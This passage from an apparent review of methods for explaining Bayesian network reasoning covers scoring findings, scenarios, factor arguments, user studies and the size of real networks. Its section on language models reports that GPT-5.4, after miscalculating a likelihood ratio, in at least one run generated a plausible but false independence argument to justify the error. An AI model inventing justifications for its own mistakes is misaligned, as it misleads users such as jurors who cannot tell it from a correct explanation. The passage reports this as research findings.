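| Sum | +2.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Implied probability of lung cancer | 0.489 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

A program that scored each finding alone would produce a misleading table, with strong evidence for cancer and none against it, even though the network gave cancer a probability of 0.055. Entering the findings one after another always produces the right total, but the individual weights then depend on the order of entry. Lacave and Díez point out this dependence in a method by David Madigan and colleagues, which displays the weights as an "evidence balance sheet". In one order the sheet has two large entries that cancel out, and in the other it has two zeros. Both sheets are correct, but a doctor's idea of what the X-ray contributed would depend on which one they saw.

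Weights add up without this trouble if the findings are independent of one another once the hypothesis is known to be true or false. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) reports that almost all earlier probabilistic programs assumed that a patient has only one disease and that the features are independent given that disease. Under those assumptions, each feature has a single fixed weight for comparing any two diseases. The Pathfinder team considered the independence assumption highly inaccurate for lymph nodes and added arrows between features. A more realistic network therefore loses some of the simplicity that made the old balance sheets easy to read.

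Pathfinder was also hard to follow, despite its exact weights. Its early versions always tried to tell individual diseases apart, and Heckerman and colleagues report that users found this confusing or counterintuitive. Pathologists preferred to separate groups of similar diseases before considering individual ones. The team kept the probabilities and let users choose among several ways of grouping the diseases.

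### Leaving findings out

Henri Suermondt's program INSITE, from the early 1990s, approached the scoring problem from the other end. It starts with all the findings, leaves some out, and measures how much the conclusion changes. Suermondt compared several measures of change and settled on cross-entropy:

*H* = Σ *p*(*d* | all findings) × log [ *p*(*d* | all findings) / *p*(*d* | remaining findings) ]

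The sum runs over the possible values *d* of the hypothesis, and the result is zero if the omitted findings made no difference.

For the patient with an abnormal X-ray and confirmed tuberculosis, leaving out the tuberculosis would raise the probability of lung cancer from 0.055 to 0.489, a change that INSITE's measure scores at 0.46. Leaving out the X-ray would change nothing, so the X-ray scores zero. These scores are better than the table of separate weights because they identify the finding that keeps the probability of cancer low. But they may puzzle a doctor who knows that tuberculosis by itself has no bearing on lung cancer. The explanation appears only when the program leaves out both findings and the probability again stays at 0.055. INSITE can test subsets this way, but 20 findings have more than a million subsets.

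INSITE then searches for chains of reasoning, the paths through the network that connect the findings to the hypothesis. It highlights the chains that agree with the overall result and shades those that conflict with it. BANTER, a medical teaching program based on INSITE, gives priority to short, strong chains and rates each chain by its weakest node, the one whose probability changes least.

When an abnormal X-ray in ASIA raises the probability of bronchitis, the chain runs from the X-ray through "tuberculosis or lung cancer", lung cancer and smoking to bronchitis. The probabilities of the four nodes after the X-ray rise by 0.51, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.06, so the chain's strength is 0.06. The reader can see both the route and how little of the effect reaches bronchitis. Finding such chains takes a lot of computation. Lacave and Díez consider this INSITE's main shortcoming, since the computation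 grows exponentially with the number of nodes and arrows. They also report that BANTER sometimes included irrelevant information and that its verbal explanations were hard to understand.

Evangelia Kyrimi and colleagues designed a more recent method for clinicians. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) summarises its explanations as having three levels of increasing detail: the key evidence, the flow of information through the network, and the impact of that evidence. A busy doctor can stop after the first level. A 2020 version selects the important findings automatically and runs faster.

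Sevilla and colleagues give an example of a first-level explanation for an ASIA patient with an abnormal X-ray and no shortness of breath. The probability that the patient does *not* have bronchitis rises from 55.0% to 80.7%. The explanation lists normal breathing as the significant factor in favour and no significant factor against. The X-ray does count against the conclusion, because without it the probability would have been 84.7%, but this difference of four percentage points evidently fell below the program's threshold. Leaving out such a small effect is sensible, but a reader who knows about the X-ray can't tell from the text whether its effect was weak or absent.

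### Signs and stories

Henrion and Druzdzel wanted explanations that resembled the way people already think, so they asked volunteers to reason aloud about why a man named Harry was sneezing. Harry first notices small paw prints on the furniture and later hears a small dog barking in the next room. Most participants almost never used numbers. They agreed that the prints should make a cold less likely, because they suggest a cat, which could also explain the sneezing. They also agreed that the barking should make a cold more likely again, because the dog accounts for the prints.

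The volunteers reached these answers in two ways, and the researchers turned both into algorithms. Qualitative propagation follows the direction of each change through the network and ignores its size. For the barking dog, the trace has four steps:

1. Barking is evidence for a dog.
2. The dog helps to explain the paw prints, which weakens the evidence for a cat.
3. A cat being less likely makes an allergy less likely.
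4. The allergy is now a poorer explanation for the sneezing, so a cold becomes more likely.

Steps 2 and 4 are cases of explaining away, and Henrion and Druzdzel proved exactly when that pattern occurs. Suppose two independent causes share an effect, and the effect has occurred. Confirming one cause lowers the probability of the other if

*P*(effect | both) × *P*(effect | neither) < *P*(effect | only the first) × *P*(effect | only the second)

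If the left side is larger, confirming one cause raises the probability of the other. For ASIA's two diseases and the X-ray, the left side is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, so confirming tuberculosis lowers the probability of lung cancer. In the previous section's altered version, where one disease alone produced an abnormal film only 10% of the time, the right side is 0.01 and the effect reverses. A program can therefore use the table to find the direction of the effect, which a person can't tell from the arrows.

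The first published version of the scheme required yes-or-no nodes and a single path between any two of them. ASIA doesn't meet the second condition, because smoking leads to shortness of breath through both lung cancer and bronchitis. A later version passes signs between neighbouring nodes as messages, but it can only report "unknown" when opposite signs meet. Lacave and Díez write that this happens very often.

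Influences conflict in ASIA when a breathless patient, whose smoking habits the doctor does not know, turns out to have bronchitis. Bronchitis suggests smoking, which makes lung cancer more likely, but it also explains the breathlessness, which makes lung cancer less likely. The signs of the influences aren't enough to determine which effect is larger. Using the network's probability tables, the doctor can calculate that the probability of lung cancer falls from 0.103 to 0.078. Silja Renooij and colleagues tried to resolve such conflicts without numbers by marking influences as strong or weak and letting a strong one outweigh a weak one that opposes it.

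More of the volunteers' reasoning took the form of stories, which Henrion and Druzdzel called scenarios. QIQ lists the most probable stories compatible with a hypothesis, then those incompatible with it, and compares them. If the only evidence is that Harry sneezed, the two main stories are that he has a cold and there is no cat (0.47), and that he has no cold but a cat is causing an allergy (0.48). A few less likely stories bring the total probability of a cold to 0.52. The program then explains that the two main stories are so close in probability because colds and cats are about equally rare.

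Stories explain the example that the table of weights handled badly. After ASIA's abnormal X-ray, there are four possible stories: lung cancer alone (0.484), a false alarm with neither disease (0.424), tuberculosis alone (0.087) and both diseases (0.005). If a test then confirms tuberculosis, the first two are ruled out. Tuberculosis alone is about 17 times as probable as both diseases, so the probability of lung cancer falls to 0.055. The reader can see that the X-ray supported cancer only while tuberculosis was in doubt. The list also shows the probability of a false alarm, which a reader could miss if given only the 0.489 probability of lung cancer.

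The method depends on a few scenarios accounting for most of the probability. Henrion and Druzdzel thought that two to four scenarios were enough in many real cases, but they gave no count of such cases. The number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of uncertain nodes, so a program that prints only the top few could omit many unlikely ones that together matter a great deal. QIQ limits this risk by printing the total probability of the scenarios it omits.

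### Accounting for the findings

A doctor may care more about what is wrong with the patient than about how the network reached a probability. The standard way to explain the evidence in this sense is to find the most probable combination of values, the MAP problem from the previous section. The answer is hard to compute and can be a poor explanation.

Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, illustrate this with Mr. Smith, who goes hiking if he is healthy and usually stays at home if he is not. He comes back from his holiday alive. If the network has a single value for "hiking", the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If the modeller replaces that value with 100 identical trails, the most probable explanation becomes that he was ill and stayed at home, although nothing about Mr. Smith has changed. Splitting "hiking" divides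 its probability among 100 combinations, each less probable than the one in which he was ill and stayed at home.

The combination must also include a value for every quantity in question, even irrelevant ones. Applied to all three of ASIA's diseases after an abnormal X-ray, the MAP method returns both lung cancer and bronchitis. Bronchitis has no effect on the X-ray and is in the answer only because of its link with smoking.

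Yuan and colleagues proposed choosing the explanation that the findings support most strongly, and including only as many quantities in it as needed. Their score is the odds of an explanation after the findings divided by its odds before. For a single disease, the logarithm of this score is the weight of evidence. After the abnormal X-ray, lung cancer scores 16.4, tuberculosis 9.7 and bronchitis 1.3. The method also handles explaining away. Once lung cancer is in the explanation, adding tuberculosis makes the abnormal X-ray no more probable, so the longer explanation scores lower.

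Yuan and colleagues tested the method on networks that included ASIA and two small circuits. It gave short, sensible answers where several rival methods did not, but the researchers themselves judged which answers were sensible. A high score does not make an explanation likely, so a doctor would need to see both the score and the probability. On the scale the researchers borrow from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, the evidence for tuberculosis is "substantial", but the probability of tuberculosis is only 0.092.

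### Factor arguments and how faithful they are

The methods so far either treat findings one at a time or ask the reader to work out how they interact. Sevilla and colleagues tried to let the program decide which findings belong together. Their method builds what they call factor arguments, each a route or web of routes along which evidence flows from the findings to the quantity of interest. It works as follows:

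1. The program lists the paths from each finding to the target that never visit a node twice.
2. For each path, it moves from table to table and calculates how much the evidence changes the odds at each step.
3. It compares the effect of several paths taken together with the product of their separate effects. If the two nearly agree, it presents the paths as separate arguments; otherwise it merges them.
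4. It ranks the arguments by strength and writes out the strongest in sentences.

The third step is the most important. Suppose a lamp lights only when two fair coins both land heads. The odds that it is lit are 1 to 3 before anyone looks, and seeing either coin land heads triples them. Multiplying the two effects would give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, but the lamp is certain to be lit when both coins land heads. The program therefore presents the coins as a single argument.

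For an ASIA patient with an abnormal X-ray and a negative tuberculosis test, the program also combines the two findings. Its explanation is that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or lung cancer" strongly more likely, and that this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer strongly more likely. The program chooses each adverb by the change in log-odds, using "strongly" for a change of more than 1 and "tenuously" for one below 0.1.

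Sevilla and colleagues also measured whether their explanations match the network's own answers, which earlier proposals seldom attempted. The formula for each step is a heuristic that, they admit, has no clear meaning in probability theory. To test it, they multiplied the effects of all the arguments for a conclusion and compared the resulting probability with the one from message passing, a standard inference algorithm in which neighbouring nodes exchange information. They ran 200 random queries on each of seven published networks with 5 to 37 nodes.

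The mean error was between 0.07 and 0.14, which they call somewhat large. An error of 0.10 would mean, for example, that the arguments for lung cancer added up to 0.59 when the network's answer was 0.49. The rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities was at least 0.92 on every network, so the arguments nearly always ranked more probable conclusions above less probable ones. But the method tends to give arguments too much strength, and a rank correlation does not penalise this. Message passing is only approximate in networks with loops, so the arguments were compared with a good estimate of the right answer.

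The error and the correlation did not get noticeably worse in the larger networks, but the running time did, because the number of paths can grow factorially with the number of nodes. Even after limiting each argument to a combination of two paths, Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method for networks of around 20 nodes with a treewidth of about two. ASIA is well within that range, but the 25-node part of MUNIN that worried Critchley in 1988 would be above it.

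These figures are among the few published measurements of how faithful an explanation of a Bayesian network is, and they show that a program can compute a roughly faithful one for a small network. They come from comparing one program's output with another's, so they do not measure whether people can understand the explanation. For that reason, Sevilla and colleagues also tried their explanations on a small group of people.

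Other recent work addresses narrower questions. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) converts a network into a form that a program can use to explain a single decision, such as why a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate received one of three diagnoses. Its worked example has only 18 possible patients. *BayesL* (2025) gives users a formal language for writing their own queries about a network, including how one quantity influences another through a third.

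### Language models as narrators

In 2002, Lacave and Díez complained that no explanation method for Bayesian networks attempted a dialogue or took account of what the user already knew. The best programs offered a menu with a few options. With large language models, anyone can now ask follow-up questions in ordinary language. But a language model can also misdescribe the network, which the older programs were much less likely to do because they used fixed templates and exact calculations.

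Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization*, connected ChatGPT-4 to a network about French breadmaking, built from 27 measurements of dough and bread. The assistant explained statistical tests correctly in general terms but was inconsistent on the details of baking. The quality of its answers depended heavily on how the developers wrote out the graph as text and on whether the variables had English or French names. Renaming the nodes does not change a Bayesian network's calculations, so this sensitivity to names comes entirely from the language model. Twitchell and colleagues collected comments from four people and did not measure error rates.

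*An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (Keppens, 2026) tested the language model GPT-5.4 on likelihood ratios, which courts use to describe how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Keppens gave the model the complete graph and probability tables of four small forensic networks, and asked it to calculate and explain a likelihood ratio 100 times for each. On two of the networks, every answer was right apart from rounding. The errors occurred on the other two, where the question included an earlier finding.

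One of these networks has 14 nodes and concerns traces that may pass between a victim and an attacker. Investigators have already found the victim's traces on the suspect, and now find the suspect's traces on the victim. On its own, the new finding has a likelihood ratio of about 390. After the earlier finding, which had already made contact between the two likely, the ratio is only 18. GPT-5.4 gave about 390 in nearly half the runs.

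This is the same mistake as in the table of separate weights for ASIA, where a score calculated for a finding alone was used in place of its score after another finding. In at least one run, the model then generated a plausible but false argument, based on independence, to justify the error by claiming that the earlier finding made no difference in this network. A juror could not have distinguished this explanation from a correct one.

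The other network has five nodes and describes a juror who learns, after acquitting a defendant, that the defendant has previous convictions. Surprisingly, the convictions should slightly favour innocence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.66. There must have been some reason for the charge, probably hard evidence if the defendant was guilty, but more likely the criminal record if the defendant was innocent. In 4 of 100 runs, GPT-5.4 gave a ratio of 1.21, which would make the convictions evidence of guilt.

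Keppens then had ordinary software do the calculation, gave the model the exact results, and told it not to recalculate them. All the likelihood ratios were now correct, and the answers were shorter, falling from about 820 words to 390 for the five-node network. The error rates come from one model, and newer ones may do better unaided, but exact inference on networks this small takes so little computation that there is little reason to leave it to a language model.

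Correct numbers did not guarantee a useful explanation. For the acquitted defendant, the model typically noted that previous convictions had a probability of 0.11 if the defendant was guilty and 0.17 if innocent. This is true but only restates the likelihood ratio. When Keppens also supplied some of the messages that pass between nodes during inference, the model often described the explaining away that produced the result. The perfect score covers only the likelihood ratios. Keppens did not measure how consistently the model gave the right reasons from one run to the next, and left it to later work to test whether the explanations help people reason correctly.

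## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Only a few experiments have shown people explanations of a Bayesian network, and they measured different things. Two compared doctors' judgements before and after they received a network's advice. In three others, people reported whether they felt they understood, and one large recent experiment measured whether people's answers were correct. None gave people a faulty network and counted how many noticed.

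### Doctors using a network

The earliest of these experiments tested INSITE, the program that explains a conclusion by leaving findings out. Suermondt and Cooper (1992), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, recruited six anaesthesia residents and seven final-year medical students. Every participant worked through ten cases, each with a short description of an operation and nine monitor readings. They first wrote down the problems they suspected and what they would do next. They then consulted ALARM, a 37-node network for interpreting such readings, and answered again. In half the cases they could also ask INSITE to explain ALARM's conclusions.

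Suermondt and Cooper paired participants by experience and cases by difficulty, then randomly chose which cases each participant would see with explanations. An anaesthetist who had worked on neither program judged whether each diagnosis was correct. Thirteen participants each assessed ten cases, for a total of 130 assessments, 65 with explanations and 65 without.

| Result after using the computer | ALARM alone | ALARM with explanations |
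|---|---|---|
| Added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Reduced the share of wrong diagnoses | 13 | 16 |
| Became more confident, in the anaesthetist's judgement | 19 | 31 |
| Became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| Rated ALARM's model worse than "captures essence" | 14 | 24 |
| Rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |

The main benefit was that people with explanations rarely added a wrong diagnosis. Suermondt and Cooper reported p = 0.03 for the difference between seven such errors without explanations and one with them. That matches a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which tests only for an improvement. A two-sided test on the same counts gives p = 0.06. The test also assumes that the 130 assessments are independent, although they came from 13 people. Everyone worked in both modes, so a careless participant would probably have made errors in both. But the test can't show whether explanations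 had a modest effect on most participants or a large effect on two or three.

A more serious limitation was that ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in all ten cases. The researchers had checked this before the study because they did not want to mislead anyone. As they acknowledged, better performance in this study therefore meant closer agreement with the computer.

Suppose a network is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation raises the share of its advice that users accept from 70% to 90%, whether or not the advice is good. Users would accept 16 more correct diagnoses and 4 more wrong ones, but a study that used only the 80 cases in which the network was right would miss the 4 wrong ones. INSITE's explanations may have informed people or merely persuaded them, and the counts are consistent with both. The rise in confidence is welcome only if the explanations informed people. Suermondt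 and Cooper listed as an open question whether explanations of misleading advice would create false confidence or help users reject it.

One result does suggest that people looked at the model critically. Participants rated ALARM's model as too simple in 24 assessments with explanations and 14 without, although the network was the same. Suermondt and Cooper thought the explanations had shown users how many possibilities ALARM left out. They called the difference statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.10, and ratings better than "captures essence" were also slightly more common with explanations (11 against 9). Nobody asked the participants what was missing, so we cannot tell whether they had found real gaps.

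Nearly three decades later, *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar study with 16 clinicians. The network in this study predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in the first ten minutes of an injured patient's hospital care. Each clinician assessed ten real cases, then saw the network's prediction for all ten and a three-level explanation for half. As in the INSITE study, the researchers used only cases the network had classified correctly.

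Clinicians who saw an explanation trusted the prediction no more than matched colleagues who saw the prediction alone (p = 0.82), and they found it no more useful for confirming or revising their own view. Their plans for the patient were the same before and after they used the computer. This is disappointing because physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey had ranked explanation as their top requirement, although 16 clinicians are too few to rule out a modest effect.

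Explanations improved only the risk ratings for patients who had coagulopathy, which were higher with explanations (p = 0.048). For patients without it, Kyrimi and colleagues tested whether explanations lowered the ratings, and got p = 0.98. If that test was one-sided, as its wording suggests, a value so close to 1 means that ratings tended to be higher for these patients too. The explanations may have made clinicians more worried about all the patients. One clinician commented that the weighting leaned towards a greater chance of coagulopathy.

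Kyrimi and colleagues also compared the explanations with the clinicians' own reasons. In 71% of responses, the explanation included at least half of the factors the clinician had named. This measure is lenient because extra factors did not lower the score, so an explanation that listed every finding would have scored 100%. Clinicians rated about 65% of the explanations as clear.

The clinicians' written comments are more informative about checking the model. One clinician asked whether a lactate level of 4.5 would count against coagulopathy and a level of 4.6 in favour of it. Another asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the first level of the explanation but only partly supportive at the third. A reviewer of the model would ask such questions, and the clinicians raised them even though they had been shown only correct predictions.

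### Asking people whether they understand

Doctors are hard to recruit, and later researchers mostly turned to other participants and to questionnaires. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people from various professions to act as detectives in a case where Mark is dead with stab wounds and Jane says she had a knife. The participants read several sets of notes on the case, all based on the same network. One set was a tree of arguments, another compared scenarios, a third was a table in the style of Kyrimi's three levels, and a fourth described the most probable explanation in sentences. The researchers also included a plain picture of the network as if it were one more method.

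The plain network did surprisingly well. It and the scenarios were voted the easiest to understand, with 11 votes, and 11 people said the network gave them the most insight, compared with four for the scenarios. The table did worst. Eleven people voted it the most confusing, and 13 could not draw any conclusion from it. With the scenarios, 12 people reached a conclusion without expressing doubts. However, Butz and colleagues pointed out that the scenario method may have had an advantage because the network was originally built to demonstrate it.

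Butz and colleagues state that these numbers measure perceived understanding, not whether anyone understood correctly, so a participant who confidently misread the network would have counted as a success. Some probably did misread something, because participants complained nine times about unexplained percentages and seven times about unexplained arrows or drawings.

*Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), a fuller article on the same homicide case, again asked people about their perceived understanding. Butz (2024), whose doctoral thesis *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* includes the study, explains that it was about user experience, so it mattered whether people believed they understood, "no matter if there is an actual causal understanding or not". The researchers chose a murder because they could reach few medical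 professionals during the pandemic, and a story kept other volunteers interested. In *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2022) used another questionnaire to ask which "what if" explanations people perceive as useful, for example those that change something a person could act on.

Sevilla and colleagues also relied on ratings when they tested their factor arguments, which trace the routes of evidence through a network. They recruited 25 people with backgrounds in computing and engineering from their professional contacts, and dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed it. Each participant saw two of three scenarios based on the ASIA network. The three scenarios involved reasoning from cause to effect, from effect to cause, and between two causes of the same effect.

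Participants compared the factor arguments with Kyrimi's method and with a baseline that only stated the probabilities before and after the evidence. They rated factor arguments 4.10 out of 5 for helping them understand how and why the probabilities changed, compared with 3.24 for the baseline and 3.15 for Kyrimi's method. When participants chose the most helpful of the three, factor arguments received 27 votes, the baseline 9 and Kyrimi's method 5.

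The preference for factor arguments over Kyrimi's method is fairly convincing, because the order of the two varied and participants didn't know which one the researchers had invented. The comparison with the baseline is weaker, since everyone saw the baseline first and had more practice by the time they read the others. Strikingly, Kyrimi's explanations did no better than bare probabilities. Some participants could not see why the text had disregarded a piece of evidence, a problem caused by leaving out small effects. Others found the factor arguments too detailed.

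Ratings from a much larger group support the same conclusion. Babakov and colleagues showed 124 members of the public part of a network about car accidents. In one scenario, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical bills came to about $10,000. These facts raised the network's probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants saw this prediction first on its own and then with factor arguments. Most agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

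Everyone saw the explanation second and answered different questions about it, so there is no comparison group. The researchers analysed only 88 of the 124 participants. Those left out included 25 who scored below 4 out of 5 on an introductory quiz. Excluding them was reasonable for studying attentive readers, but it removed many of the people who found networks hardest. Participants also had no way to know whether they should trust the prediction.

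Participants' written comments were more probing than their ratings. Some asked where the initial probabilities came from, and why "no damage" was the most likely outcome before any facts were known. These people had little or no training, but they raised the question that Cheeseman had asked about MUNIN in 1988, and explaining the reasoning could not answer it. Other participants noticed that the text and the picture did not match, because the text described changes step by step while the picture showed only the final probabilities.

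People may prefer an explanation that does not help them. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) tested explanations of a robot that talks with groups of people. The robot is controlled by a Bayesian neural network, which has uncertain weights and is not a Bayesian network in the sense used here. When 20 participants compared two styles of explanation side by side, they chose the hierarchical style in 45 of 80 comparisons. But people who had seen either style were no better at predicting what the robot would do next than people who had seen no explanation.

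### Marking the answers

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, avoided this problem by asking questions with right answers. They recruited people in the UK online, most of whom had little or no experience with Bayesian networks. After a tutorial about a car battery, 55 people had dropped out, run out of time or failed the test. The researchers randomly assigned the remaining 124 to see explanations in words, in coloured and animated diagrams, in both forms, or not at all, and paid them 25p for each correct answer.

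One of the two test networks concerned Dermascare, an invented skin condition that people may get from visiting Podunk Beach or using a certain sunscreen. Both Dermascare and a genetic mutation can cause peeling. Even a network this small needs explaining, because sunscreen use affects the probability of Dermascare in two opposing ways. It directly lowers the probability by 4 percentage points, but people who use the sunscreen have probably been to the beach, which raises the probability by 32 points, for a net rise of 28.

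Each form of explanation raised the average mark by 0.21 to 0.51 out of 1 on three kinds of question: which finding mattered most, how strongly evidence acted along a given path, and how one cause of peeling changed what the peeling implied about the other. On the last kind, which tests explaining away, the odds of a correct answer were about five times as high with both words and diagrams as with neither. People with explanations did no better on control questions that they could answer from the story, so they were not simply more able or more motivated.

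Explanations did not improve answers, however, when a question needed one more step. In one such question, participants who had read about the sunscreen had to say how the probability of Dermascare would change if they learned that someone had also eaten an ice cream sold at the beach. The ice cream makes a visit to the beach more likely, and therefore also Dermascare. Nyberg and colleagues blamed the short training, and there were only three such questions. Even so, the pattern suggests that many participants did not learn how the network worked but found the answer in the explanation, which often contained the correct option, such as "greatly increases".

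The comparison group also had less information than the phrase "no explanation" suggests. Its members saw the graph and the probabilities, but they could not open the conditional probability tables or enter findings to see what changed, as users of ordinary software can. The researchers made two versions of each network that looked almost the same but had different correct answers, so that nobody could find the answers by common sense. Without the tables, the comparison group could hardly have worked some of them out. The experiment shows that a good explanation gets information across quickly, but not that explanations are better than exploring the whole network.

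This study is still the best evidence that explanations of a Bayesian network can improve understanding. Nyberg and colleagues credit only one earlier study, the 2022 detective study, with measuring comprehension, but by Butz's own account it measured perceived understanding.

### Whether people reason as a network does

People need less explanation if they already reason roughly as the network does. Henrion and Druzdzel's volunteers did so when they thought aloud about a sneezing man, but that story was familiar and involved one event at a time. Nyberg and colleagues cite research showing that people often have trouble with the rules for which observations affect which variables. According to other work they cite, even experts cannot predict how evidence will travel through a long chain of probability tables, or which of several paths is strongest.

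Some participants in Babakov and colleagues' study got the basics wrong in a quiz, even though they had just read an introduction to nodes, arrows and tables. Asked to pick out an example of a node, 79 of 121 correctly chose "Patient lives in a polluted area", but 22 chose the probability that a patient has lung cancer and 16 chose an arrow. Fifteen thought that an abnormal X-ray could not affect any other node because no arrows leave it, although they had just read that evidence can also travel against the arrows. The introduction did not cover explaining away, which the researchers thought might be too difficult for the general public.

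The explanations people consider good also differ from those computed from a network. In *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, Pacer, Williams and colleagues taught participants about small causal systems involving alien diseases or the ecology of lakes. In one story, a fever occurs only if two proteins are present. Disease A produces both, while disease B produces one and either C or D produces the other. Participants learned how common each disease was and wrote the single best explanation for a fever. The researchers analysed answers from 109 people, some of whom had been given a simpler causal system than this one.

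Among people who received the system with four causes, as either the fever story or an equivalent story about lakes, 43% answered "B and C" and 40% answered "A". Disease A has a probability of 0.016, while B and C occur together with a probability of 0.015. Pacer and colleagues were surprised that so many people preferred the less probable and more complicated answer. But "B and C" becomes the more probable answer if each answer means that the patient has the named diseases *and no others*. The probability before the fever is considered is then 0.0133 for "only B and C" and 0.0110 for "only A". People who picture complete scenarios could reasonably prefer B and C.

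The researchers compared the answers with the results of four formal methods. Yuan's method, which favours explanations that the findings strongly support, and a method based on causal influence matched people's choices better than methods that look for the most probable explanation. In a second experiment, 165 people rated explanations they were given, and the same two methods again did better. The standard method of finding the most probable combination was at some disadvantage, because it can rank only explanations that give a value to every disease, and only 2 of the 13 offered in the fever story did. The experiments still support Yuan's complaint that a network's most probable combination is often not what people want to be told.

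People may also disagree about which arrows belong in the network. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people read descriptions of ASIA's eight variables, without seeing the network, and judged for each pair whether one causes the other. They mostly agreed on some pairs but disagreed widely on others, even though the subject was smoking, coughs and X-rays. Reviewers who compare a network with their own beliefs would presumably disagree in the same way, and only some of their objections would be correct.

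Building a network may teach people more than reading one. BARD is an online system in which small groups of beginners build a network together, with training and structured rounds of discussion. In 2020, Kevin Korb and colleagues reported that BARD groups solved reasoning problems better than people working alone. The groups also had teammates and training, so the comparison does not show how much the network contributed. People who have built a model also know what each node means and why each arrow is there, which an outside reader has to work out.

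### Noticing a model's mistakes

The best-known experiments on whether a visible model helps people catch its errors used a simple linear model, not a Bayesian network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the model's help. Some participants could see how the model weighed each feature of an apartment, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight.

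People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from what was unusual about an apartment. A linear model with two features is far simpler than ASIA, so we should not assume that people will notice a network's errors because they can see its tables. However, the participants were trying to estimate a price, and were not experts asked to inspect the model. A reviewer with time and knowledge of the subject might do much better.

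More recent experiments have studied explanations of agents rather than simple formulas. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people, 37 of whom received explanations of an agent's behaviour in a game where it gathers ingredients and completes recipes. The first hypothesis was that explanations would help people recognise why the agent had failed. Testing this is closer to auditing than asking people whether they liked the explanation. But finding the cause of a known failure, as the QMR-DT team did with its thyroid case, is easier than noticing an error that nobody has pointed out.

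There is modest evidence that explanations of Bayesian networks help people. People prefer some explanations to others, and a well-designed one helps beginners answer questions about a small network. The evidence about auditing consists of INSITE's ratings and a few perceptive comments from clinicians and the public. A deliberately damaged version of ASIA can illustrate one reason to doubt that explanations written for users will help much with auditing.

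An error in a network can be easier to spot in the raw numbers than in an explanation. Suppose that someone mistypes the false-alarm rate of the X-ray as 0.50 instead of 0.05. An abnormal film then raises the probability of lung cancer to 0.10 instead of 0.49. A factor argument would still show, correctly, that the film makes cancer more likely. On the scale that Sevilla and colleagues use for their adverbs, the exact change would drop from "strongly" to "moderately", and few readers would object to that. A radiologist who looked at the probability table would see at once that 0.50 is too high, because far fewer than half of healthy patients have abnormal X-rays.

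Pratt's missing arrow would be even harder to find from an explanation. Programs that trace evidence through a network can only follow arrows that exist, so the link he wanted between heavy smoking, lung cancer and bronchitis would not appear in the text. Researchers could test whether explanations help by planting both kinds of error in a network, then giving some reviewers only the graph and tables and others the explanations as well. They could count the errors each group found, the correct parts it wrongly criticised and the hours it needed.

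## Construction records: how checking got harder as networks grew

ASIA has 18 parameters, so a reviewer who spent a minute on each would finish in 18 minutes and could then look for missing arrows like the one Pratt found. Networks built for real use are far larger. Their builders often recorded how many numbers they needed, where they got them and how long the work took. We can use these records to estimate how long a full check would take and to see which shortcuts made the networks possible.

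### How much there is to check

The network sizes below come from bnlearn's repository, except those for QMR-DT and CPCS, which their builders reported. The last column shows how long it would take to check every parameter at one minute each. The QMR-DT parameter count consists of one number per arrow, one prior per disease and one leak probability per finding.

| Network | Subject | Nodes | Arrows | Parameters | Hours to check |
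|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | invented chest clinic | 8 | 8 | 18 | 0.3 |
| ALARM | monitoring under anaesthesia | 37 | 46 | 509 | 8 |
| ANDES | physics tutoring | 223 | 338 | 1,157 | 19 |
| HAILFINDER | hail forecasts | 56 | 66 | 2,656 | 44 |
| QMR-DT | internal medicine | 4,574 | 40,740 | 45,314 | 755 |
| PATHFINDER | lymph-node diseases | 109 | 195 | 72,079 | 1,201 |
| MUNIN | nerve and muscle disorders | 1,041 | 1,397 | 80,592 | 1,343 |
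| MILDEW | fungicide use on wheat | 35 | 46 | 540,150 | 9,003 |
| CPCS | liver and bile-duct diseases | 448 | 908 | — | — |

The number of nodes in a network is a poor guide to the work of checking it. MILDEW has two fewer nodes than ALARM and the same number of arrows, but more than a thousand times as many parameters, mainly because its builders divided quantities more finely. A node with *k* values needs *k* − 1 numbers for every combination of its parents' values. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no parents therefore needs 8 numbers, but if all four nodes had ten values, it would need 9 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 9,000.

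At about a minute per number and 1,800 working hours a year, a reviewer would need a little over a week to check HAILFINDER, eight months for PATHFINDER and five years for MILDEW. The work can also grow quickly within one project. The 25-node part of MUNIN that worried Critchley in 1988 had 1,161 numbers, or 19 hours' work, and the full network has about 70 times as many.

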